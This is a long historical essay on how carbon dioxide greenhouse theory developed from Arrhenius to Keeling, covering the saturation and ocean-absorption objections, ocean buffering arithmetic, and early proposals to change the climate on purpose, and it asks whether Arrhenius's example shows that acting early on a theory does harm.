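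The physicists Rubens and Ladenburg had made more useful measurements in 1905. By their figures, carbon dioxide absorbed about 22.5% of the Earth's radiation, and doubling the gas would raise this to nearly 25%. That was much less than Arrhenius had assumed in 1896, but it meant that absorption was not saturated. Arrhenius recalculated the temperatures from their data, allowing for the radiation that escapes from the cold outermost carbon dioxide and for the loss of water vapour as the air cools. He found that halving the carbon dioxide would cool the Earth by 3.9°C.

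In 1913 Arrhenius wrote that this probably settled the dispute. Kayser (1913), in *Ueber die Arrhenius'sche Theorie der Eiszeiten*, replied that it was settled, but against Arrhenius. Kayser maintained that halving or doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would have no effect.

E. O. Hulburt, a physicist at the US Naval Research Laboratory who mostly worked on radio waves and the upper atmosphere, made the next serious calculation in 1931. He calculated the temperature of the air from much better absorption data than Arrhenius had used. According to the American Institute of Physics, his first answer made the ground unreasonably hot because he had let heat travel upwards only as radiation. Air that hot at the bottom would rise, so he added a rough allowance for convection. This gave a sea-level temperature of 290 kelvin, against a measured 287, and about 4°C of warming for a doubling of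 carbon dioxide. He concluded that Arrhenius's explanation of the ice ages was possible. He published in the *Physical Review*, which few meteorologists read, and hardly anyone noticed the paper in the twenty years before Brooks pronounced the theory dead.

The evidence that changed people's minds came from military research. During and after the Second World War, the American military funded studies of the upper atmosphere, where its bombers flew, and of infrared radiation, which might help it detect an enemy. At sea level, gas molecules collide so often that their spectral lines broaden and overlap. The new measurements showed that at low pressure a band separates into narrow lines with gaps between them. The most important carbon dioxide lines did not exactly overlap the water vapour lines, so carbon dioxide could absorb radiation that passed between them.

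In 1952 the physicist Lewis Kaplan used a computer to show that adding carbon dioxide to the upper atmosphere must change its balance of radiation. Finding the effect on the ground required calculations for the whole atmosphere, layer by layer and wavelength by wavelength. Gilbert Plass, a physicist who worked on infrared at Johns Hopkins University, did them out of curiosity.

Plass (1956), in *The Carbon Dioxide Theory of Climatic Change*, calculated the upward and downward radiation at every kilometre from the ground to 75 km, for three levels of carbon dioxide. He found that doubling the gas would warm the surface by 3.6°C under clear skies, or 2.5°C with average cloud. Like Arrhenius, he mainly wanted to explain the ice ages.

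Plass quoted Brooks's verdict on water vapour and gave two reasons to reject it. The first was that water vapour thins out so quickly with height that carbon dioxide controls the radiation between 12 and 18 microns even a short distance above the ground. The second was that the absorption lines of the two gases fall at random relative to each other, so the fractions of radiation they let through can be multiplied. If water vapour lets through 50% and carbon dioxide 60%, together they let through about 30%. If adding carbon dioxide lowers its figure to 54%, the total drops to 27%, so the extra gas still blocks a tenth of what was getting through. Plass estimated that water vapour would reduce the warming he had calculated by no more than 20%, and that carbon dioxide lines he had left out would offset at least part of that reduction.

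He also responded to the saturation objection. *Is CO2 Saturated in the Atmosphere?* (2023) reproduces the passage. He agreed that the air is opaque for about a micron on either side of the centre of the band, but wrote that the objection left out the hundreds of carbon dioxide lines outside that range.

Plass's 3.6°C falls within the range that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change now considers likely. Gavin Schmidt (2010) asked in *The carbon dioxide theory of Gilbert Plass*, on the website RealClimate, whether Plass had been prophetic, lucky or both. Plass was mostly lucky about the size of the warming. He assumed that each degree of surface warming sends an extra 0.0033 calories per square centimetre per minute to space, which is about 2.3 watts per square metre, compared with 3.8 in the calculation above. His 2.5°C under average cloud therefore implies that a doubling holds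 back about 5.8 watts per square metre, whereas the modern figure is 3.7. With modern values for both quantities, his method gives about 1°C. His two errors happened to make up for the feedbacks he had left out. Plass warned readers that the 0.0033 was provisional and told them how to correct his temperatures once somebody had a better value.

His critics doubted the numbers too. He had ignored possible changes in clouds and water vapour, and the meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby expected "many strong revisions". Kaplan, whose work had helped to reopen the question, became his chief critic. But the dispute was now about how much the Earth would warm. Absorption by water vapour and the saturation of carbon dioxide's absorption bands were no longer good reasons to dismiss the theory.

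The picture of the atmosphere as a slab lasted longer than the objection. Plass himself wrote in *Carbon Dioxide and the Climate*, an *American Scientist* article for general readers, that the atmosphere has the same properties as the glass in a greenhouse.

### Judging by reputation

Sinick's shortcut of siding with the more accomplished scientist gives the right answer here, since more carbon dioxide does warm the Earth, but the scientist's accomplishments were a poor reason to believe it.

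Ångström had better credentials than Arrhenius on the subject they were arguing about. As WordDisk's *Knut Angstrom* describes, he had concentrated on the Sun's heat, the radiation the Earth gives off at night and the air's absorption of both, and he had invented instruments to measure them. Arrhenius was a chemist who had spent a year working with someone else's observations of the moon. Much of his fame came from chemistry, for which he received the Nobel Prize in 1903, three years after Ångström published.

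Asking the specialists would not have given the right answer either. Kayser claimed in 1913 that everyone who had experimented on absorption by carbon dioxide found Arrhenius's theory wholly inadequate. He got his account of the physics from his brother Heinrich, a professor in Bonn. Kayser was exaggerating, because Arrhenius had done such experiments himself, and Rubens and Ladenburg had found that more gas absorbed more heat. But most of the experimenters he listed were against the theory, and a geologist who went with the majority would have concluded that doubling carbon dioxide does nothing.

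Readers also couldn't tell from reputation which of Arrhenius's claims to accept. A reader who trusted him over Ångström would have been right about the direction of the effect, but would also have accepted his claim that carbon dioxide absorbs across most of the infrared, which Ångström correctly denied.

Koch had changed the amount of gas by only a third, using a radiation source much hotter than the ground, and his experiment put an upper limit on the change in absorption without showing that it was zero. By 1905, a direct measurement had also shown that doubling the gas increased absorption by a tenth. A careful reader who knew these results in 1910 could not have been confident about how much the Earth would warm, but would have had little reason to think it would not warm at all.

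## The objection that the oceans would absorb the carbon dioxide

A scientist could accept all of Arrhenius's physics and still believe that burning coal would never change the climate much. Seawater holds about fifty times as much carbon as the air. If new carbon divides between air and sea in the same proportion as existing carbon, 50 of every 51 tonnes that people burn would end up in the water. Readily accessible fuel contains about ten times as much carbon as the air, so burning all of it would raise the carbon dioxide in the air by only about a fifth. At the 4°C per doubling that Arrhenius used in 1908, this would cause about 1°C of warming.

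This objection disputed the size and pace of the effect, not the mechanism. It also fit the belief, shared by nearly all scientists, that nature keeps itself in balance. The American Institute of Physics describes rough calculations in which plants grow faster in air with more carbon dioxide and use up any surplus. In 1948 one respected expert wrote that the "self-regulating mechanisms of the carbon cycle can cope" with the carbon from fuel. According to a well-known 1924 estimate, fuel burning would take 500 years to double the carbon dioxide in the air, even if the oceans absorbed none of it. Like Arrhenius's dates, that estimate holds only if fuel burning does not grow.

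The objection is partly true, because the sea does take most of the carbon over many thousands of years. Arrhenius had allowed for this by assuming that it would absorb five-sixths. But the air touches only the top of the ocean, and if surface water mixes slowly with the deep water, carbon dioxide can build up in the air in the meantime. To conclude that it would not build up over the next century, a scientist had to assume either that the surface water could hold its share of the new carbon or that it sank quickly and made room for more. In the 1930s nobody had calculated how much carbon the surface water could hold or measured how quickly it sank.

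### Callendar's case

Guy Callendar, an engineer and steam expert who studied the weather in his spare time, revived the greenhouse theory in 1938. He wanted to show that the warming had already begun, so he took monthly temperatures from 147 weather stations around the world. He found that the land had warmed by about 0.3°C between 1880 and the late 1930s (Anderson, Hawkins and Jones, 2016, *CO2, the greenhouse effect and global warming*). Growing cities warm the thermometers inside them, so he compared city stations with rural ones and found "no secular increase of temperature due to city influence".

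This part of his work has lasted very well. *On increasing global temperatures* (Hawkins and Jones, 2013) compares his series with a modern one that draws on more than 2,000 stations by 1935, and finds a correlation of 0.81 between them.

The carbon dioxide data were much worse. Chemists had been measuring the gas since the nineteenth century, but a change in the wind could change a reading. They had found more near a flock of sheep and less in London on a bank holiday. Callendar kept only the measurements he thought represented clean air. A sceptic could fairly have complained that this let him choose the answer, although measurements of old air trapped in ice have since shown that he chose well.

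Historians disagree about how large a rise in carbon dioxide Callendar found. The American Institute of Physics gives about 10% over a hundred years, and Fleming, in *The Carbon Dioxide Theory of Climate Change*, gives 10% since 1900. Anderson and colleagues give 6%, for 1880 to 1935. The lower figure fits the rest of his 1938 argument better. He estimated that fuel burning had produced 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and that three-quarters of it had stayed in the air. The part that stayed contained about 31 billion tonnes of carbon, or roughly 5% of what the air then held. The 10% figure may come from his later papers, since by 1958 he estimated that the level in the mid-1950s was 12% above that of 1900.

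Whether carbon dioxide had risen by 10% or 6% affects how much of the warming Callendar was attributing to it. He calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 2°C, at the bottom of the range that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change now considers very likely. At that sensitivity, a 10% rise gives nearly 0.3°C, enough to account for all the warming he had found, while a 6% rise gives about 0.17°C. Hawkins and Jones report that he expected about 0.03°C of warming per decade from carbon dioxide and observed about 0.06°C, so in 1938 he was attributing around half of the warming to burning fuel.

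Even half of the warming was probably too much to attribute to carbon dioxide. Hawkins and Jones think the warming of those decades had several causes, including carbon dioxide, a natural fluctuation, changes in the Sun, and recovery from large volcanic eruptions in the late nineteenth century. According to *The Sky is Rising!*, a commentary on Callendar's paper edited by Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011), the human influence does not stand out from natural variation until the 1970s.

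George Simpson, a leading meteorologist, was in the audience when Callendar presented the paper. He had written in 1929 that scientists now generally accepted that changes in carbon dioxide could have no appreciable effect on climate. He called the match between the gas and the temperature "rather a coincidence" and, as Perkowitz recounts in *Physics World*, dismissed Callendar as a non-expert. That dismissal was a poor argument, but Simpson was largely right about the coincidence. Callendar had the right theory, but most of the warming he used to support it came from something else.

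Anyone Callendar had persuaded with thermometer readings soon had reason to change their mind. Temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere fell from the 1940s, and by around 1970 the climate historian Hubert Lamb and many others thought this cast doubt on greenhouse theory. Callendar's calculation of how carbon dioxide traps heat did not depend on those readings, and it was the better reason to believe him.

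Callendar's other critics also raised valid objections. One noted that he had left out the heat that rising air carries upwards. Warmer air would also hold more moisture, which might form clouds that reflected sunlight and cancelled the warming. Callendar admitted that nobody could yet calculate these effects.

Callendar answered that the thin layer of surface water would soon take up all the carbon dioxide it could, and that the rest of the ocean would need thousands of years to reach the surface and meet the air. He calculated future carbon dioxide levels for an ocean that turns over in 2,000 years and for one that takes 5,000. Archer and Pierrehumbert's volume gives a modern estimate of about 1,000 years. It also puts the share of emissions that stays in the air at about half, while Callendar's figure was three-quarters. He was too pessimistic on both, but much closer than people who expected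 the sea to absorb nearly everything.

His critics had little way of knowing that. When a reviewer asked for more detail on how he thought carbon moved between air and sea, Callendar replied that his notes on the subject were eight times as long as the rest of the paper and that he had no room for them, so he left out the part of his argument that bore most directly on the standing objection. Nobody knew how fast the oceans turned over, and his view that they did so slowly was a guess, as was his critics' view.

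Callendar calculated that the Earth would warm by 0.16°C by the end of the twentieth century. Anderson and colleagues consider this much too low, since the Earth warmed by about 0.6°C over the century. They fitted a curve to his results and applied it to the greenhouse gases and haze that people actually put into the air, which gave 0.52°C of warming for the whole century. Callendar's main error was assuming that emissions would stay constant.

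### Carbon-14 and a misleading answer

In the 1950s chemists found a way to track carbon from fossil fuels. Cosmic rays constantly make carbon-14 in the upper air, a radioactive form of carbon that decays over thousands of years. Coal and oil are so old that they have none left. Burning them therefore dilutes the carbon-14 in the air, and the wood that trees grow each year preserves a record of the dilution.

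Hans Suess, a chemist at the US Geological Survey, studied tree rings from the previous century and reported in 1955 that newer wood contained carbon from fuel, but barely 1%. He concluded that the oceans were taking up most of the carbon people released by burning fuel. His measurements were preliminary, and about ten years later he reported a much higher figure.

Roger Revelle, director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, hired Suess to continue the work there. Revelle had begun studying the chemistry of seawater in the early 1930s. After the war, the US Navy, which supported many kinds of ocean research, became his main source of outside money. In May 1955 the Navy exploded a nuclear depth charge far below the surface of the Pacific. The radioactive residue spread in sheets only about a metre thick that covered a hundred square kilometres. Revelle's group concluded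 that radioactive waste in the upper layer of the ocean might stay there for many years.

The American Institute of Physics' *Roger Revelle's Discovery* quotes a scientist who wrote in 1957 that recent estimates of how long a carbon dioxide molecule stays in the air before it enters the sea ranged from 16 hours to about 1,000 years. Revelle and Suess calculated about ten years. Two other teams used similar data and got similar results, and all three teams estimated that the whole ocean turned over in several hundred years.

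This seemed to support the objectors. If the sea takes in a molecule after ten years and carries it to the depths within centuries, it would seem to have ample time to absorb emissions that most people expected to grow slowly. Yet Callendar still insisted that carbon dioxide in the air had risen markedly. Revelle and Suess could have reconciled the figures by adjusting their assumptions about forests, but nobody could check those assumptions, and Suess remarked that he was "not too happy about the whole thing."

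### Ocean buffering

Revelle found that the chemistry of seawater limits how much added carbon dioxide the oceans can absorb. When carbon dioxide dissolves in seawater, only a small part remains as dissolved gas. Most of it reacts with water and with carbonate, a substance already in the sea, to form bicarbonate, which cannot escape into the air. This is why the sea can hold so much carbon. But each reaction uses up some carbonate and leaves the water slightly more acidic, so a larger part of the next batch remains as gas and goes back into the air.

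As a result, when the total carbon in surface water rises by 1%, the dissolved carbon dioxide rises by about 10%. Chemists call this ratio the buffer factor. Air and water are in balance when the carbon dioxide in each has risen by the same percentage, so if it rises by 10% in the air, the total carbon in the water has to rise by only about 1% to restore the balance. This chemistry limits how much extra carbon dioxide the surface ocean can hold, an effect called ocean buffering.

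Suppose the air holds 600 billion tonnes of carbon and the surface ocean holds 1,000 billion, and leave the deep ocean out for now. Without buffering, an addition would divide in proportion to what each already holds, so the sea would take 1,000/1,600, or about 62%. With a buffer factor of 10, let the air gain a and the sea gain s. The percentage rise in the air must be ten times the percentage rise in the water:

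a/600 = 10 × s/1,000

This makes s one-sixth of a. Out of every seven tonnes, the air keeps six and the sea takes one, or about 14%.

The deep ocean changes the result only after it has had time to mix. If the whole ocean holds fifty times as much carbon as the air, or 30,000 billion tonnes, the same arithmetic gives the lower row of this table.

| Water in contact with the air | Share the water takes, without buffering | Share with a buffer factor of 10 |
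|---|---|---|
| Surface ocean only | 62% | 14% |
| Whole ocean, after thousands of years | 98% | 83% |

The objectors relied on the figure of 98% for the share of new carbon the oceans would absorb. Buffering lowers that share to 83%, which is Arrhenius's five-sixths, so even at full equilibrium the air keeps about eight times as much of the new carbon as they supposed. Over a century, the surface-water figure of 14% is the better guide, though the true share is higher because some carbon reaches deeper water in that time.

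The same example shows how carbon-14 could mislead careful people. Suppose burning fuel adds 100 billion tonnes of carbon. The carbon in the air rises from 600 to about 686 billion tonnes, or 14%. Molecules keep crossing between the air and the sea in both directions, and within a few decades the carbon from fuel has mixed evenly through the air and the surface water. It then makes up 100 of the 1,700 billion tonnes in the two combined, or about 6%. The carbon-14 in new wood would be diluted by about 6%, and anyone who took that for the rise in carbon dioxide would underestimate the rise by more than half. They would be right that most of the carbon from fuel, about 60 billion tonnes, had gone into the sea, but about 46 billion tonnes of older carbon would have moved from the sea into the air in exchange.

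Revelle's ten-year figure and his account of ocean buffering were therefore both correct. The ten years is how long one molecule of carbon dioxide stays in the air before it enters the water. It doesn't measure how long the extra carbon dioxide lasts, because another molecule usually leaves the water to replace it.

Revelle used no new measurements for this. Chemists had tabulated the reactions in the 1930s. The few people who had studied the question wanted to explain the ice ages, so they had worked out how much carbon dioxide seawater gives off when it warms. They had no reason to ask how much extra gas it would absorb at a given temperature. The ocean objection was therefore reasonable in 1910 or even 1938, but it survived for its last twenty years mainly because nobody had done the calculation.

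The calculation did not settle the matter either. *Carbon dioxide exchange between atmosphere and ocean* (Revelle and Suess, 1957) still argued for most of its length that the sea had absorbed most of the carbon from fuel. The paragraph on buffering stands apart from the rest, and in the archived draft it is on a strip of paper taped to the finished text. Ernest Anderson, who worked on one of the other two teams, was sceptical when he heard of "Revelle's idea that 80% of the CO2" would stay in the air, because nobody knew how much plants took up. Callendar, who had most to gain from the result, read the paper and wrote in 1958 that he still didn't understand why the oceans were taking up so little.

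### Constant emissions and growing ones

Revelle also recalculated the future rise in carbon dioxide, assuming that industry would keep emitting it at the 1950s rate. On that assumption, he found that the level would stop rising after a few centuries, at no more than 40% above where it started.

If the deep ocean removes a fixed share of the excess carbon each year, the excess can only grow to a certain level. Suppose people add 2.5 billion tonnes of carbon to the air each year, and the deep ocean removes 1% of the accumulated excess. At first the excess is small, so the ocean removes little. Once the excess reaches 250 billion tonnes, the ocean removes 2.5 billion tonnes a year, which matches what people add, and the rise stops. If the atmosphere originally held 600 billion tonnes of carbon, that is an increase of about 42%.

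If emissions instead grow by 4% a year, while the ocean still removes 1% of the excess each year, the removal never catches up. Write E for the emissions in a given year, g for their growth rate and k for the ocean's removal rate. After a while the excess approaches E/(g + k), so it grows as fast as emissions do. The share of all past emissions still in the air is then g/(g + k), which is 0.04/0.05, or 80%.

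Revelle partly saw this. Harrison Brown, a geochemist at the nearby California Institute of Technology, had been thinking about how quickly population and industry were growing. In 1953 he had predicted that the world would have six billion people by 2050. This seemed radical, but the population passed six billion before 2000. Before sending off the paper, Revelle added a remark that the build-up might become significant in the coming decades if fuel burning kept rising exponentially, but he didn't change the curve or its ceiling.

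Arrhenius, Callendar and Revelle all had good reason to know that people were burning more fuel each year, but none of them projected that growth in his main forecast. Although each knew more about the atmosphere or the sea than the one before, this did little to make their predicted dates more accurate, because the largest error was in their estimates of future fuel use.

Two meteorologists in Stockholm, Bert Bolin and Erik Eriksson, corrected both faults in 1959. They explained buffering so clearly that for some years other scientists cited them for it rather than Revelle. In their model, only about the top 2% of the ocean mixed quickly with the air, and they assumed that industry would grow exponentially. As Bolin and Bischof (1970) later pointed out, Bolin and Eriksson also showed that the carbon-14 evidence from wood was consistent with a larger share of the carbon having stayed in the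 air.

Bolin and Eriksson forecast that carbon dioxide would rise by about 25% by 2000, faster than anyone had publicly suggested before. The forecast's accuracy depends on the starting date. According to Science News' *Science Past from the issue of May 9, 1959*, Bolin told the US National Academy of Sciences that the 25% covered the 150 years up to 2000. Carbon dioxide rose by 30% in that time, from about 285 parts per million to about 370, so the forecast was slightly low. The American Institute of Physics says the rise reached 25% in 2010, which makes sense only if it is measured from the level of the 1950s. By that measure, the forecast was ten years early. Either way, it was a good forecast for four decades ahead, and far better than the forecast of a 40% ceiling some centuries later.

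Bolin also told the academy that the increase over the previous hundred years was probably about 8%, not the 2% people usually quoted. Nobody could yet tell from direct measurements which figure was right.

### Keeling's measurements

By the mid-1950s several researchers wanted better measurements of carbon dioxide in the air, and a Scandinavian group had set up fifteen stations to make them. The readings jumped from day to day, and those at one station could be twice as high as those at another. If burning fuel added about half a percent a year, as Bolin estimated, variation this large could hide the rise for decades. A leading authority wrote that it seemed "almost hopeless to arrive at reliable estimates" from measurements in limited areas. He thought people would have to measure at many places at once for many years.

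This was a sensible conclusion from bad data. Much of the variation came from how the Scandinavian group analysed its air samples, though nobody recognised this until much later.

Charles Keeling had been measuring carbon dioxide in California, and he thought he could find the sources of the variation in its level and remove them. New infrared instruments were about ten times as precise as the older methods. Most scientists thought the instruments were too expensive and saw no use for such precision, since the level seemed to vary so much. Keeling thought precise instruments would show how much of the variation was real if he put them far from factories, traffic and forests. He chose Antarctica and the top of Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii.

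Revelle and Suess had enough money to hire Charles David Keeling. Revelle wanted only a snapshot of carbon dioxide levels around the world that somebody could repeat in twenty years to see whether the average had gone up. He expected large differences from place to place and planned to average them out.

Keeling detected the rise in carbon dioxide in far less than twenty years. In the Northern Hemisphere, he found that the level falls each summer, when plants are growing, and recovers in the winter. This cycle was regular enough for him to compare one year with the next. The Scripps CO2 Program's *The Early Keeling Curve* describes how the average at Mauna Loa was higher in 1959 than in 1958, and higher again in 1960. *The Concentration and Isotopic Abundances of Carbon Dioxide in the Atmosphere* (Keeling, 1960) reported a "small but persistent increase" in Antarctica, based on just two full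 years of data. The increase was about as fast as one would expect if the oceans were not absorbing most of the carbon from fuel.

A sceptic in 1960 could have asked for more than two years of data. Keeling lost funding for the Antarctic station soon afterwards, but he kept the Mauna Loa measurements going with one brief gap, and the carbon dioxide level rose every year. Keeling later wrote in *Influence of Mauna Loa* that Callendar had presented the idea convincingly but without solid evidence of a rise.

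A longer record also allowed scientists to test the ocean objection directly, by comparing the carbon people released with the amount that stayed in the air. A 1977 National Academies report did this for 1959 to 1973. Carbon dioxide in the air rose from 316.2 to 330.0 parts per million, a gain of 29.2 billion tonnes of carbon. Industry had released 51.8 billion tonnes. The oceans and plants together had absorbed 44% of that, and 56% was still in the air, compared with the 2% expected from the simple fifty-to-one argument.

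## Proposals to change the climate on purpose

Arrhenius hoped for a warmer Earth but did not suggest that anyone should warm it on purpose. Others did, in proposals ranging from a remark at the end of a scientific paper to a plan for a dam between two continents.

### Burning coal for the climate

Nils Ekholm, a Swedish meteorologist and lifelong friend of Arrhenius, was a careful man. He withdrew from a balloon expedition to the Arctic because he thought the balloon leaked too much hydrogen, and the men who flew in it in 1897 all died. In 1899 he pointed out that burning coal at the existing rate could eventually double the carbon dioxide in the air, and he had no doubt that this would noticeably warm the Earth. He thought people could "regulate the future climate of the Earth" and prevent another ice age by controlling how much of the gas they produced and consumed.

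Ekholm understood why carbon dioxide was the gas to control. Water vapour condenses when the air cools, so it cannot keep a cold, dry region warm by itself. Carbon dioxide is rarer, but it stays in the air at any temperature found near the ground. The warmth it causes lets the air hold more vapour, so people who controlled carbon dioxide would also control water vapour.

An English version of his paper came out in 1901 and spread the idea widely, but it gave readers nothing to do, since at the rate of burning he assumed, carbon dioxide would not double until far in the future. Ångström had published his saturation objection the year before, and most of the few people interested in the theory soon gave it up.

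Ekholm was right that carbon dioxide can hold off an ice age. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Human-made climate change suppresses the next ice age* describes a 2016 study which found that moderate emissions are already enough to postpone the next one by 50,000 years. But the researchers did not expect an ice age for another 50,000 years even without those emissions, so anyone who wants to use carbon dioxide to prevent one has a reason to leave the coal in the ground until it is closer. Most of the gas from coal burned now will be gone long before anyone needs it, although about a fifth will stay in the air for many thousands of years, according to an estimate that the American Institute of Physics quotes from a 2005 report.

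Ekholm didn't say when the ice would come, so his suggestion, as stated, is not wrong. A reader who took it as a reason to burn more coal immediately would have understood the mechanism and sensibly wanted to avoid glaciers, but would still have done the wrong thing by misjudging how fast the climate would change.

Nernst had a more definite plan, which was to burn useless coal seams in mines that were too hard to work and let the carbon dioxide escape into the air. The plan is known only from the memory of the physicist James Franck, who had known Nernst in Berlin about half a century before Kuhn and Goeppert Mayer (1962) recorded his account in *Interview of James Franck and Hertha Sponer Franck*. Nernst relied on Rubens's measurements, which had shown that absorption was not saturated. He expected a warmer climate and better plant growth.

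It is hard to tell how serious Nernst was. He told Franck that the only way to win support for such a project was to write a detective story about it, and asked Franck to co-write it. Franck was willing, but thought Nernst's reasoning was wrong. Nernst was comparing carbon dioxide in a small tube with carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, where it constantly collides with other gases. These collisions widen the range of wavelengths it absorbs, and Franck believed this made absorption in the atmosphere total.

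Franck said that Nernst saw the point. Franck was right about the collisions, but his conclusion repeated the saturation objection and fails for the same reason as Ångström's. Franck did not tell his interviewers what became of the detective story. If his objection ended the plan, a false argument about the mechanism stopped a project whose real fault was the harm the warming would do.

Nernst's fires would have had to be enormous. Arrhenius calculated that the coal burned in 1904 would raise carbon dioxide by one part in 700 if all the gas stayed in the air. He estimated 4°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide, so one degree would require about 19% more of the gas. To produce that much, the fires would have had to burn about 130 times as much coal as the world burned in 1904, or about 800 times as much if the sea absorbed five-sixths of the gas, as Arrhenius thought.

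### Melting the Arctic

The best-known schemes of the 1950s and 1960s did not use carbon dioxide. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko considered spreading soot or another dark powder on the Arctic sea ice from aircraft, so that the ice would absorb more sunlight and melt. Sea ice reflects more than half of the summer sunlight, while open water absorbs more than nine-tenths, so he thought the water might then take in enough heat each summer to keep the ice from coming back. Without the ice, ships could use the Soviet northern coast all year, and Siberia would have milder winters.

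Pyotr Borisov, a Soviet engineer, proposed melting the Arctic ice with water from the Atlantic. He wanted to dam the Bering Strait, which is about 85 km wide and separates Siberia from Alaska, and pump cold surface water out of the Arctic into the Pacific. Warmer, saltier Atlantic water would flow in to replace it.

No government built the dam or blackened the ice pack. Crews have opened frozen harbours with dark powder, but the Arctic ice covers about ten million square kilometres. Covering it at one gram per square metre would take about ten million tonnes of powder, which the next snowfall would bury. The dam would have been very expensive, and the two countries that would have had to pay for it had nuclear missiles aimed at each other.

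Nobody could say what would happen to the weather elsewhere, either. Harry Wexler, the head of research at the US Weather Bureau, looked at several schemes of this kind in 1958 and wanted meteorologists to compute the results first, in case the cure was worse than the ailment. The American geologists Maurice Ewing and William Donn had proposed in 1956 that an ice-free Arctic Ocean supplies the moisture for heavy snow on the land around it, and that the snow builds up into ice sheets. If they were right, melting the ice to warm Siberia would have started an ice age. Other scientists later rejected the theory, but in 1960 a cautious engineer could not have ruled it out, and Budyko's plan was meant to be hard to reverse.

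Even a correct forecast would have left people disagreeing about whether they wanted the result. A review in *Reviews in History* of James Fleming's book *Fixing the Sky* retells a nineteenth-century story about a "Rain King" who offers the people of Philadelphia weather on demand. The washerwomen want sunshine and the umbrella makers want rain. When he finally makes it rain, nobody is satisfied, and people who used to put up with bad luck now suspect one another.

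Budyko came to think that carbon dioxide might provide some of the intended warming. In the 1970s he welcomed the warming from fossil fuels as a way to prevent future ice ages. Ekholm had hoped for the same thing, though he knew far less about climate than Budyko did. According to the American Institute of Physics, Callendar had also hinted that rising carbon dioxide might eventually tip the Earth into a lasting warmer state, and he did not think this a bad prospect. Arctic sea ice has since been shrinking at an accelerating rate, although neither the soot nor the dam proposal was carried out.

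### Reflecting particles on the ocean

In November 1965 a group of five American scientists, chaired by Revelle and including Keeling, told the White House that the warming might be unwelcome. Their paper was an appendix to the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965), a long report on all kinds of pollution. Physics Today's *Climate science 50 years later* calls the appendix the first official warning on the subject from scientists to policy-makers.

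Revelle's group allowed for growth in the use of fuel, which Arrhenius, Callendar and Revelle himself had failed to do in their main forecasts. They estimated how much carbon dioxide people would have released by 2000 under three assumptions, and supposed that half of it would stay in the air, as half had since 1958.

| Growth in fuel use after 1959 | Carbon dioxide released by 2000, as a share of what the air held in 1950 | Resulting rise in the air |
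|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 14% |
| 3.2% a year, the average for the previous century | 42% | 21% |
| 5% a year, the average for 1954 to 1962 | nearly 60% | 30% |

The climate estimates were based on a 25% rise in carbon dioxide over the nineteenth-century level. The actual rise was about 30%, at the top of the projected range.

They were much less sure about temperature. Using the work of the meteorologist Fritz Möller, they calculated that 25% more carbon dioxide could warm the surface by 0.6 to 4°C, depending on how water vapour responded. They suspected that these figures were too high, because Möller had left out the heat that rising air carries upwards. The modern best estimate of climate sensitivity gives about 1°C. They were also tentative about whether the changes would be good or bad. They listed faster plant growth as a possible gain and the melting of the Antarctic ice as a possible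 danger, and concluded that the changes "could be deleterious from the point of view of human beings".

The group proposed changing the climate in the opposite direction. Ships or aircraft would scatter very small, buoyant, reflective particles over large areas of ocean to send more sunlight back to space. The group estimated that enough particles to partly cover a square mile would cost perhaps $100, and that a 1% change in reflectivity would cost about $500 million a year. Considering how much the climate matters, they wrote, "costs of this magnitude do not seem excessive". They added that the same technique might stop hurricanes from forming.

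The effect was about the right size on either reading of "1%". The Earth receives an average of about 340 watts of sunlight per square metre and reflects about 30% of it. Raising that share to 31% would remove 3.4 watts per square metre, nearly as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide adds. If "1%" meant a hundredth of the existing reflection, the change would remove 1 watt per square metre, nearly cancelling the 1.2 watts from a 25% rise in carbon dioxide.

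The price is less convincing. At $100 a square mile, $500 million covers five million square miles, or about 2.5% of the Earth's surface. To raise the whole planet's reflectivity by one percentage point, that area of sea would have to reflect 40 percentage points more sunlight, even under cloudless skies. On the weaker reading, the increase would have to be 12 points. The $100 also paid only for making the particles. The group gave no figure for spreading them, and its total works only if each coating lasts a year among waves and storms.

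They also proposed seeding the upper air to form thin, high cirrus clouds. This could easily have had the opposite of the intended effect. Just before proposing it, they noted that such clouds tend to warm the air near the ground. They hoped the clouds might change the atmosphere's circulation in some helpful way, and asked only for research.

The appendix does not propose burning less fuel, although its calculations show that holding fuel use at the 1959 level would roughly halve the rise by 2000. The wider panel had a policy tool available. As Climate Files' *1965 President’s Science Advisory Committee Report on Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide* describes, the main report suggested special taxes on polluters, and Revelle's group had called carbon dioxide "the invisible pollutant". However, neither document links the tax to carbon dioxide.

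This gap seems strange today, but the group had some excuse. They wrote that nobody could yet usefully predict the effects on climate, and they expected better computer models within two or three years. A government with that advice had little reason to restrict coal and oil, on which the whole economy ran. It could have tried spreading particles at sea later and then stopped, though nobody ever covered the oceans with them. The group also asked for precise measurements of carbon dioxide to continue for at least several decades, which was useful however much warming followed, and Keeling's measurements did continue.

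### Fuel burned for other reasons

In a history covering the 1850s to 2026, the American Institute of Physics records nobody who burned fuel to warm the planet. Nernst's fires were only an idea for a detective story, which he may never have written. People who defend high emissions because they may prevent an ice age come closest to supporting the idea, but they are defending fuel that others burn anyway.

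According to the President's Science Advisory Committee, the world used about 122 billion tonnes of fossil fuel between 1860 and 1959, and the carbon dioxide from it equalled nearly 14% of what the air held in 1950. People burned the fuel for heat, power and transport, and most of them had never heard of Arrhenius. Revelle's group wrote that mankind was "unwittingly conducting a vast geophysical experiment". The word "unwittingly" matters for any lesson about advice drawn from this history, because most people were not burning fuel on Arrhenius's advice.

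Sinick and MIRI concluded that acting on Arrhenius's theory would have done more harm than good. This is true as a conditional statement, and it is not far-fetched, since Nernst, an eminent scientist, did go from the theory to a plan for burning coal. But nobody acted on the theory, so it can't count as a case in which early action backfired. The episode shows that intelligent people can start from a sound mechanism and recommend a step in the wrong direction, but not how often others follow such recommendations or how much damage they do when they follow them. The arithmetic of Nernst's proposed fires suggests that even devoted followers would have burned little coal compared with what industry was already burning.

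A defender of MIRI's lesson could answer that Arrhenius's optimism did harm because people who expect warming to improve harvests won't ration coal to prevent it. This is possible, but for the first half of the twentieth century most experts thought that carbon dioxide had no appreciable effect on the climate, so it hardly mattered whether they thought warming would be pleasant.

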